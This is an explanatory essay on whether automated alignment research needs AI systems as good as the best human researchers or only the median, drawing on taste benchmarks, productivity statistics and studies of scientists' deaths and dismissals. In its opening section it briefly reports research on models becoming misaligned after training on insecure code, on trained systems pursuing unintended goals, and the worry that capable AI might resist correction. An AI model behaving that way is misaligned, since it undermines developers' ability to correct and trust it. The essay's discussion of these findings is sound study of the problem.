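# Does automating alignment research require AI systems as good as the best researchers, or only the median?

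## The question, and what "median" and "best" mean

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and much of it grew out of the worry that AI systems more capable than people might pursue other ends and resist correction. Part of it is ordinary computer science and part is closer to philosophy. Several AI developers and researchers now want AI systems to do most of this work, but they disagree about how good those systems would have to be.

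In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how other people can check it. Empirical alignment research is work whose results can be tested by experiment. One of his examples is a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues, who further trained language models on code with security holes. The models became notably misaligned, and not only when writing code. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the training, change the code and see whether the result holds.

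Conceptual alignment research is work that people must judge mainly by argument, because no available experiment settles it. Carlsmith's examples include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of what they called learned optimization. They argued that training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers intended. Readers at the time had little except the reasoning by which to judge these claims. Research counts as conceptual or empirical based on how it can be checked, not how difficult it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would count as empirical here because its predictions could be tested. Some questions also become empirical over time. As models have grown more capable, researchers have begun to run experiments on ideas about deception and oversight that they could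 once only debate.

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about labour. Carlsmith argues that it may take a great deal of work to make AI systems safe when they are far more capable than people, and that there may be little time to do it if AI systems speed up AI development. Human researchers are slow by comparison, and there are few of them. Roughly 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025, a count that leaves out many academics. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) write in *TASTE* only that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to reduce the risks. The argument loses its force if the problem turns out to be easy, or if developers slow down enough for people to do the work, though Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on either.

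### The question

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. Relative to a given group of human researchers, a median-level system is as able as the group's middle member, and a top-level system is as able as its best few. The question is whether a developer running a very large number of median-level systems at high speed could make the same progress on alignment as the whole human group, including its best few members, or whether that progress requires top-level systems.

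Carlsmith's milestone, adapted from a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. If people could have solved the problem unaided, then systems as good as the best people can solve it too, and sooner. This argument shows that top-level ability would be enough in that case, but not that it is required. Median-level systems might also succeed, but this is not guaranteed, because the human effort in the comparison included the best people. OpenAI's 2023 plan aimed at a "roughly human-level" system, which could mean the level of a median researcher or a top one.

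How good the systems must be also depends on what work people still do. Handover is the point at which AI systems take over the main responsibility for alignment research from people. Before handover, a few exceptional people can choose research directions for thousands of median-level systems, which then only need to carry them out well, but those few people may not keep up. After handover, the systems have to provide whatever the best people used to provide.

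### What "as good as a researcher" runs together

When people say that an AI system is as good as a human researcher, they may mean the quality of its ideas, its speed, the number of copies its owner can run, or the breadth of its knowledge. A system whose ideas are only as good as the median researcher's can still far exceed any person in the other three.

Quality is the hardest to define. Much of it is research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at interpreting the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment they choose. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use a related measure. They credit a model with twice a human expert's taste in designing experiments if it reaches the expert's score on a research problem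 with half the computing time for experiments.

Speed and number of copies both multiply the hours of work, but they aren't interchangeable, because some work has to be done in order. Jaffe and Sherburn make this point about computing time. With more hours, a researcher can learn from one set of results before planning the next, whereas extra machines only add more results to each set. Similarly, a fast researcher can make ten discoveries, each of which depends on the last, in the time a slow one takes to make the first. In that time, ten slow researchers working side by side may all still be on the first discovery.

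Past definitions have combined the quality of AI researchers with their speed and number. The AI Futures Project once defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that equals a project's best researchers while running 30 times faster and in 30 times the number, for 900 times the hours of work. Its newer definition separates research taste from coding and requires only that the system match the best researchers' productivity, so a system could meet it and still fall far short of the older one.

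In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an average run by Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an average run by a human expert, including salary and computing, so one expert run cost as much as about 32 model runs. But the ideas from 32 copies of a model would be less independent than those from 32 researchers. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and had each propose experiments, both as a single researcher and as a team. For one of the papers, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first in both setups.

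Broad knowledge does not by itself produce good ideas either. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI agents write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. When given a direction, the agents could cite literature as varied as the human community did. But by one measure, their ideas matched those in the human papers only about 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. This measures similarity rather than quality, and a proposal nobody else has pursued could be good. However, in blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper.

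### The median of whom?

"Median" only has a meaning once the group is specified. Suppose a field has 1,000 alignment researchers, ranked by ability. One leading laboratory employs 50 of them, spread evenly through the best 100, and its five strongest people set its research directions. The median researcher in the field ranks about 500th. The median researcher at the laboratory ranks about 50th, ahead of 95% of the field, and the median of the five who set directions ranks about sixth. A developer could truthfully call an AI system at any of these levels "median-level", though one at the laboratory's median would be near the top of the field. Two people who disagree over whether median-level systems are enough may simply have different groups in mind.

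Forecasters take the median of different groups. The AI Futures Project measures AI researchers against the median researcher at a leading AI developer. For its definition of superintelligence, it uses a "median professional", by which it means the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. It uses this much larger pool instead of the actual profession because, it says, professions differ in size and competence, so their actual medians are not comparable.

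The meaning of "best" also depends on how many people are compared. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Opus 5.5 beat their expert baseline, needing less than half the computing time for experiments. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task, and they recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, or about three per task. The best of three people picked at random from a field would, on average, be at the 75th percentile. These experts were not picked at random, and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, but the best of three is still a long way from the best few in the field.

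Any ranking of researchers also depends on who is judging. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good, and he asks who decides which people count as "top human experts". Some people he has met think only conceptual research matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. The two groups would name quite different people as the field's best, and an AI system could be top-level by one group's standards and mediocre by the other's.

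### One system, several levels

Even once the comparison group is settled, a single level such as "median" or "best" describes an AI system poorly, because its abilities are uneven. Leading laboratories report that AI agents write much of their code, but Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set its research agenda.

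Tests of judgement show a similar split. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with the settled preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models available at long practical tasks. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap between their practical ability and their judgement is clear.

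Research taste involves several skills. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 did well at designing experiments on a problem that someone else had chosen, with quick and clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well models choose problems. They found models worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

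Which of these levels matters depends on what limits the research. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, once AI systems do all the coding, speeding it up helps less and less because the AI developer runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends on which experiments it runs. Under one forecaster's settings, AI systems speed up coding about tenfold when their taste in choosing experiments equals that of the median researcher at an AI company. A laboratory with these systems would have superhuman programmers, but its progress would depend heavily on their middling judgement.

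### Four questions behind the answer

A large gap in ability between the median and the best researchers does not by itself show that AI systems must match the best. Suppose the best five of 100 researchers produce a tenth of the group's progress. If output simply adds up, about 11 more people like the other 95 could replace them. If the five produce half the progress, replacing them would take another 95. The difference between 11 and 95 would be enormous for someone hiring people, but barely noticeable for someone who can copy software.

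The sum above assumes that quantity can replace quality. Substitutability is how far more researchers of lower ability can make up for the lack of one of higher ability, and it surely varies with the task. A thousand median-level systems can check a thousand variants of a training method, but they may be no help if the next step is an idea that none of them would ever have. Copies also make correlated errors, which are mistakes that many of them share, so adding more copies does not cancel them out. Zhong and colleagues tried populations of agents up to 17 times larger, and the match with human research levelled off well below the human level.

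A large set of proposals is useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. Kanke's agents proposed many worthwhile experiments, but the one they ranked first was not shown to be a better choice than the one they wrote first. People find this hard too. In the study by Baig and colleagues, safety researchers agreed with one another on only about 53% of comparisons before discussing the proposals, and on 68% afterwards, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about.

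Alignment may not need the rare insight that sets the best researchers far above the median. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building trustworthy automated researchers will mainly take much more of the empirical work people already do. But he assumes that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will require new ideas that people have to judge before anyone can test them. If he is right about both, median-level systems might do much of the work of building trustworthy automated researchers and still be unable to do what safe superintelligence requires.

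## How unequal research output is, and how much of that is skill

Nobody has measured how much of the progress in alignment research comes from its best few people. In older sciences, people have counted papers and citations for a century, and the counts are nearly always heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. How large a share varies a great deal from count to count. The counts also don't show whether the people at the top are more able than the rest, luckier or better placed. This matters for automated research because a developer who could copy a great scientist would copy the skill but not the luck.

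### Papers per person

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka published counts of papers by 6,891 chemists, taken from ten years of an index to the chemical literature. More than half had written a single paper, and one had written 346. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. So for every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

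The law fits ordinary authors better than prolific ones. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, point out that Lotka left out the most prolific authors when he fitted the curve. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the full data better with a curve that starts out like Lotka's and then falls faster. If the inverse square law held up to 346 papers, the top 1% of authors would have written about 30% of the papers, but on Smolinsky's curve they wrote about 17%.

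Lotka's count included anyone who published once and then left chemistry, and it excluded anyone who never published. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, looked at laboratory staff instead and reported that some people produced papers at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's work, where more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

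A fifty-fold gap between the most and least productive staff is little evidence of how far the best are from the median. When a third of the staff publish nothing, the ratio of top to bottom can be arbitrarily large. The ratio also counts only papers, and a laboratory may employ good people whose job is not to write them.

### Several abilities multiplied together

Shockley guessed that the differences were so large because a scientist's output depends on eight abilities multiplied together: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal and persisting in making changes. His reason for multiplying them was that a failure at any one step can waste the work done at all the others.

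Modest advantages at each step multiply into a large difference in output. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight steps produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. A 63% advantage at each step is enough to produce Shockley's factor of fifty.

Few people are that much better at everything, so a more realistic example lets each person be good at some steps and poor at others. Suppose that for each ability, a person at the 99th percentile is 1.8 times as good as the median person, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25 in the logarithm of that ability. Output is the product of the eight abilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the logarithm of output is roughly normal, and output itself is roughly lognormal. If the eight abilities are independent, the standard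 deviation of the sum is 0.25 × √8, or about 0.71. A person at the 99th percentile of output then produces 5.2 times as much as the median person, and the top 1% produce 5.3% of the total.

The abilities are unlikely to be independent, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the standard deviation rises to about 1.24. The 99th percentile is then 18 times the median, and the top 1% produce 14% of the total. The number of abilities is also uncertain, since Zener later fitted Shockley's data with three factors.

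If Shockley was right that a researcher's abilities at each step multiply, an AI system's strongest abilities are a poor guide to its output. Suppose a system is 50% better than the median researcher at six of the steps, but only a quarter as good at the other two, thinking of a problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Its output would be about 0.7 times the median researcher's. If a median researcher took over those two steps, the pair would produce about 11 times as much as the researcher alone, provided that the researcher could keep up. The system could therefore look very useful while a researcher does those two steps, but turn out to be mediocre after handover, when it has to do them itself.

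### What "heavy-tailed" leaves open

If research output is lognormal, the share produced by the top 1% of researchers depends entirely on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. That share is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Writers on talent often argue that output must be lognormal, because many factors multiply, and that the best few must therefore dominate. The second step does not follow, because σ could be small.

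| σ | 99th percentile compared with the median | Top 1%'s share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 33 times | 20% |
| 2.0 | 105 times | 37% |

Output follows a lognormal distribution in all five rows. In the first row, the best people produce only slightly more than other people do, while in the last, the top 1% produce more than a third of the total.

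The measured share of the total that the top 1% account for varies just as widely. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd reviewed data from many fields and found shares from about 4% to over 80%. The highest is for the market value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator. Among authors who have spent at least six weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, the top 1% account for 46% of the weeks. Research is near the bottom of the range. Among physicists with long careers, the top 1% write 4.0% of the papers and receive 7.2% of the citations.

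Daniel and Todd compare this with routine work such as cooking, where they estimate that the top 1% produce 3.7% of output, and conclude that heavy-tailed and ordinary distributions can be much alike in practice. Their figure for cooks cannot be right. They estimate that a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as the median cook, and that even one in ten thousand produces only 2.2 times as much, so the top 1% cannot average 3.7 times the typical output. Those estimates imply a share of about 1.9%. The best physicists' share of papers is therefore about twice the best cooks' share of cooking, which is a real difference, but it is still far below the top start-ups' share.

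Measured inequality depends as much on the group chosen as on the field. The top 1% of Lotka's chemists wrote about 17% of the papers, against 4.0% for the physicists, and much of the difference must come from the many chemists who published only once. Daniel and Todd suspect that more select groups are usually more unequal, but their data include counterexamples. For example, the top fifth of directors of major American films took 80% of the box office, while the top fifth of the 200 most successful directors took only 40% of that group's total.

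The meaning of "median-level" depends on the comparison group. Among physicists with long careers, one at the 99th percentile has 7.5 times as many citations as the median, but a little under twice as many as one at the 95th percentile. If the comparison group is a leading laboratory whose typical member outranks 95% of the field, the gap between its median and its best researchers may be much smaller than the gap across the field.

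Management researchers have had a similar argument about work in general. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether a normal curve or a power law, the kind of curve Lotka used, better fit each of 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, covering more than 600,000 people. The power law fit better in 94% of the samples, and they concluded that a small group of star performers produces much of the output in many kinds of work.

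Comparing two curves shows only which one fits better, and both may fit badly. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had already re-examined 24 sets of data that earlier papers had described as power laws. They ruled out a power law in seven. In all but one of the other 17, a different heavy-tailed curve fitted about as well. The choice of curve hardly matters for describing past output, but the curves give very different estimates of how good the best person in a million would be.

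The choice of measure is a more serious problem. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted researchers' articles in each field's leading journals, which leaves out everyone who never published in one. Beck and colleagues replied in 2014 that the skew came largely from measures of this kind. In their examples, neither call-centre workers' average time per call nor basketball players' points per minute has a heavy tail. A player's season total also depends on playing time, and coaches give the best players more of it. Daniel and Todd put little weight on either side of this dispute because they doubt the statistical methods behind the more specific claims. Beck and colleagues' examples are still useful because scientists also differ in how much time, money and help they get.

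### Skill, luck and the number of papers

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, a 2016 study of physicists by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to separate skill from luck. They began with 236,884 authors in the *Physical Review* journals and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

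Each scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any paper in between. Most scientists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote in each period fully explains this.

Luck and the number of papers a scientist writes don't fully explain the impact of their best paper, although that result might suggest they do. Sinatra and colleagues tested this idea with a model in which each paper's impact is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist, and some scientists write more papers. The model could not reproduce how strongly the impact of a scientist's best paper depended on that of their other papers, or how much it rose with the number of papers they wrote.

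They then gave each scientist a fixed personal factor, Q, and set the impact of a paper equal to Q × p, where p is drawn at random from the same pool for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 6 gets twice the citations of one with a Q of 3 from an equally lucky draw. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

Luck accounts for 82% of the differences between individual papers and Q for 18%, because on a log scale the luck term p has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21. Over a career, luck largely averages out. For a scientist with 28 papers, the median number in the study, it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in total citations. The rest comes from Q and from how many papers the person writes. Total citations depend on Q multiplied by the number of papers, and the number of papers varies more than Q, with a log variance of 0.33.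 Persistence and opportunity to publish therefore explain at least as much of the total as whatever Q measures, although Daniel and Todd take the model to show that Q is the main reason careers differ.

Q matters more for a scientist's best work. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a scientist with a Q of about 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. A scientist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect one with 250 citations. If both double their output, the scientist with the lower Q can expect only seven more citations for their best paper, while the other can expect more than 50 more.

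Those two scientists are near opposite ends of the profession, but the same figures can be used to compare the median scientist with one at the 99th percentile of Q, who gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper. The gap is much wider for highly cited papers. About one in 25 of the 99th-percentile scientist's papers reaches 100 citations, against one in 470 of the median scientist's, a ratio of about 19. At 250 citations the proportions are about one in 290 and one in 14,000, a ratio of nearly 50.

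These last ratios depend on the lognormal curve holding far out in the tail. Daniel and Todd think the study gives at most weak evidence for that, because Sinatra and colleagues did not compare the lognormal with other heavy-tailed curves. Even if the curve does not hold there, when most of the variation between papers is luck, a small shift in a person's average changes the frequency of extreme results far more than it changes the average itself.

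There is good evidence that a scientist's Q stays stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers, and in 95% of them the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking by number of papers did worst. Liu and colleagues later found that scientists have hot streaks, short periods when their work does unusually well, so Q may not be quite constant.

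It is much less clear what Q is. Sinatra and colleagues call it an ability, but they say they do not know how much it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community. They also note that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something other than the person. A physicist who spends 30 years at a famous university, with excellent students and well-read preprints, would have a high and stable Q even with ordinary talent.

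The model also doesn't separate skill at choosing problems from skill at execution. It treats each project's potential as luck, with the same odds for everyone, so a scientist who regularly chose better problems would just appear to have a higher Q. This makes the model harder to apply to AI systems, which seem to be better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

### Success that leads to more success

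In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The credit brings them money, students and readers, which help them do more work that people notice.

A process like this can produce very unequal output with no difference in ability. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price worked out a general theory of it and found that Lotka's inverse square law is a limiting case. Suppose all scientists are equally able and each writes one paper. Each paper makes the next more likely, so someone with one paper has a 1 in 2 chance of writing a second, someone with two has a 2 in 3 chance of writing a third, and so on. Half of them will stop at one paper, a sixth at two and a twelfth at three, while one in 100 will write 100 or more. The number of scientists with n papers falls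 off roughly as 1/n², much as Lotka's counts did.

The findings on physicists' careers limit how far fame can explain citation counts. If fame brought a scientist many more citations for work of the same quality, the papers after a big success should draw more citations than those before it. Sinatra and colleagues found that papers written after a scientist's most-cited one drew about as many citations as papers written before it.

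Success may still help scientists write more papers. Physicists whose best papers were the most successful almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while output barely rose for the others. Those whose first ten papers did well were also slightly more likely to stay in research. So some of the variation in the number of papers, the largest single source of differences in total citations, may come from advantage built up over time. An advantage that someone has from the beginning, such as a place in a leading department, would not show up as a rise after a success, because it would already be part of their Q.

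Better evidence that ability matters comes from measurements made before a career starts. Daniel and Todd cite a study by Agarwal and Gaulé of people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later and 4.5% more citations, so ten additional points were associated with about 55% more citations. The relation was almost as strong among people who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university, so the university does not explain much of the difference. Later citations also cannot have raised a school student's score. Some part of the gap in output is therefore due to ability, or to something else already present at 18, even among people who are all exceptionally good at mathematics.

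### What pay shows

The pay of AI researchers is even more unequal than physicists' citations. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading AI developers, who earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. If pay tracked ability, an AI system as good as the best researchers would be worth hundreds of ordinary researchers.

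The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why pay need not track ability in this way. The superstar effect, as he called it, requires that one person's work can reach a very large market, and that more work of lower quality is a poor substitute for better work. Small differences in talent can then produce enormous differences in income. A singer can reach every listener at once, and few people would accept two concerts by their second-favourite singer in place of one by their favourite. A plumber can mend only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more.

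Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both conditions. One improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. Because computing power limits how many experiments a developer can run, hiring more people does not make up for choosing the wrong experiments. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing for research, and one candidate would make that computing 2% more productive than the next-best candidate. If the extra productivity is worth as much as the computing it saves, the developer could pay the better candidate $100 million a year more and still break even. The two candidates might be hard to tell apart on an ordinary test.

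Top salaries are also high for reasons that don't require a great difference in ability. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and many manage teams. The companies also believe they are racing for a very large prize, so they may pay more than the work is worth to anyone else.

According to Epoch AI, if the best researchers really were 100 times better, simulating one of them would speed up AI progress much more than simulating an average one. The choice matters much less if the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap.

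Rosen's second condition weakens this conclusion. Epoch AI illustrates the condition with a developer that can run ten large experiments at once. An outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. The gap is small, but no number of very good researchers can close it, because they all get the same two insights. So the superstar effect is a reason to think both that the best researchers are only modestly better and that adding more researchers cannot make up the difference. Anyone who uses it to argue that median-level systems would be enough has to explain why many copies of an AI system would succeed where many people do not.

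### How large the differences in ability are

Citations, papers and pay all exaggerate differences in ability. Pay is the worst guide, because competition can turn a tiny advantage in ability into a huge difference in pay. Total papers and citations are better, but they also reflect opportunity and time spent in research. Q comes closest to measuring lasting skill, and its distribution is surprisingly narrow. The top 1% of physicists have only 3.1% of total Q. The scientist at the 99th percentile has 2.9 times the median Q, and the one at the 99.9th percentile has 4.1 times. In a field of about a thousand people, that would make the best researcher roughly four times as productive per paper as the median one.

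The true gap in ability might be smaller, since Q includes the effects of institutions and reputation. It might also be larger, because the 2,887 physicists had all stayed in the field for 20 years, and the people who left early were probably less able on average. Citations are also a poor measure of the most important work, since a paper that opens up a new field may have five times as many citations as a competent one but be far more than five times as valuable. Surveys that ask AI researchers how much better their best colleagues are than the median ones avoid this problem, but they measure opinion.

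If a gap of this size holds for alignment research, and if researchers' outputs can simply be added together, four median-level systems would match the best person in the field. The gap matters much more if progress depends on rare results, for which it is about fifty to one in the physicists' figures. A developer could still run about fifty copies of a median-level system, but they would close the gap only if their attempts were independent and somebody could recognise the successes.

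Physics may also be a poor model for alignment. It has established methods and well-known open problems, so a physicist of ordinary ability can nearly always do something useful. Daniel and Todd ask whether some early-stage fields, perhaps including parts of AI safety, require a minimum level of ability to contribute anything at all. If so, a fourfold difference in ability could separate researchers who make progress from those who make none, and we couldn't use the average productivity of physicists to estimate how many median-level systems could replace the best researcher.

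Counts of output cannot settle this, because they show who made a discovery but not whether someone else would soon have made it. The deaths and dismissals of leading scientists are a more direct test, because they show what their remaining colleagues could do without them.

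## What happened when leading researchers were lost

Economists have studied how research fared after scientists died suddenly or lost their posts for political reasons. Heart attacks and dismissals under racist laws are unrelated to how well the scientists' colleagues were doing, so similar scientists who lost no colleagues show roughly what would have happened otherwise. Simply comparing scientists who have famous colleagues with those who don't would be misleading, because good scientists seek one another out.

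### The collaborators of scientists who died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) selected about 10,000 eminent life scientists in the United States, roughly 5% of the profession, based on their funding, citations, patents or honours. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The economists tracked 5,267 coauthors of the scientists who died, all of whom held posts at American medical schools. They matched 96% of these coauthors with researchers who had a similar career stage, past output and history of collaboration, but whose eminent collaborator was still alive.

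After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, counting papers in frequently cited journals more heavily. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery.

Losing a working partner explains little of this. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last about nine years before the death. Those who had worked with the star often or recently did not do significantly worse than the others. Losing the star's influence does not seem to explain it either. Coauthors did not do significantly worse if the star had sat on the panels that award government grants, had been at the centre of the collaboration network or had trained them.

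The estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's in subject keywords, and by about 6% for the rest. Output fell by about 11% for coauthors of the most cited stars and by about 3% for coauthors of the others, though this difference is only borderline statistically significant. The amount of grant money the star controlled made almost no difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

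The average star had 47 such coauthors, so a 5% fall in each one's output adds up to the yearly output of about two and a half people, on top of the papers the star would have written. A count of a scientist's own papers and citations therefore leaves out part of what the scientist contributes. Many of the coauthors were accomplished too, and about 28% of them and their matches were themselves on the list of eminent scientists.

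The study covers only people who had published with the star, so it cannot show whether rivals or strangers did better once the star was gone. Some stars may also have helped their coauthors through influence over journals, which Azoulay and colleagues did not measure.

### The newcomers who took their place

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of eminent scientists affected researchers who had not collaborated with them. The title paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, about half after a long illness and most of the rest suddenly.

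The study built a subfield around each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same subject. The median subfield had 58 papers by the time the star died. The study compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 in which a similar star lived on.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfield's total output rose by about 5%, although a rise of that size could be due to chance.

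The new papers were unusually highly cited. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 38% more papers that ranked in the most cited 1% of their year, but no more papers that ranked in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on the subfield's usual questions, but they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the star's work.

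Few of the stars could have kept these outsiders away directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel and another three had edited a journal. Yet the rise was about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more cited stars and about 4% in the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a famous scientist.

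Both sets of findings can be true because *Superstar Extinction* follows people and the later study follows subfields. A coauthor who relied on the star's ideas publishes less after the star dies, and does not recover. Researchers who never relied on those ideas enter the subfield with different ones, so it carries on without much loss. Some coauthors may also have moved to other topics, since their total output fell by much less than their output in the star's subfields, though this compares two studies with different samples.

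The recovery of these subfields supports only limited conclusions. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. They also made the most difference where the star's own group had been losing momentum, so they were replacing a leading scientist in decline. They were not obviously of median ability either, since so many of their papers were among the most cited in biomedicine, and the deaths may mostly show that one very good scientist can take over from another.

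The size of the profession matters too. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so there were many people who might bring a fresh approach to a small problem. Alignment has only about 600 full-time people, though it could recruit from machine learning. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small teams, or particle physics, where everyone needs the same expensive machines.

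### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

German universities lost many scientists at once after April 1933, when the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. Within two years, universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. In several studies, the economist Fabian Waldinger has compared departments that lost many of their best people with departments that lost nobody.

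Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found that scientists who kept their posts in the departments with the worst losses did not publish less afterwards, even where the people who left had been very good. They would have published less if working near excellent colleagues made a scientist more productive. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), describes the data, which cover every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938.

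This is much stronger evidence about departments than about science as a whole. Physicists of the time wrote to one another constantly. If Einstein's departure from Berlin hurt physicists in Munich as much as those in Berlin, comparing the two cities would show no effect. Waldinger cautions that the result does not mean the dismissals left German science unharmed.

In the 2009 draft, Waldinger also studied the loss of coauthors, wherever they worked. A scientist who lost a coauthor of average quality published about 13% less in physics and 16.5% less in chemistry, and the loss was larger if the coauthor was better than average. Output fell only for scientists who had published with the lost coauthor in the previous four years. This pattern looks more like the loss of a working partner than the lasting loss of ideas among American life scientists, although Waldinger found some evidence of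 an effect beyond joint papers. The abstract of the 2012 article does not mention these estimates, so they deserve less weight than his result for departments.

Students depended on leading researchers much more than established colleagues did. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate how a department's quality affected its doctoral students. When the quality of the professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals most harmed the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

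Great mathematicians may pass on research taste by teaching students which problems are worth their time. They can also write letters that get students jobs, so the figures for dissertations are better evidence of teaching than those for professorships, though editors might also have favored a famous colleague's students. If taste does pass from person to person, the best alignment researchers may be most useful for training AI systems, and losing them before they had done so would mean losing more than the papers they would have written.

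The third study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities in the Second World War. A department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations when it lost 10% of its scientists, but by only 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings. The fall persisted in the long run after the loss of scientists, whereas output recovered after the loss of buildings. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other good scientists to a department.

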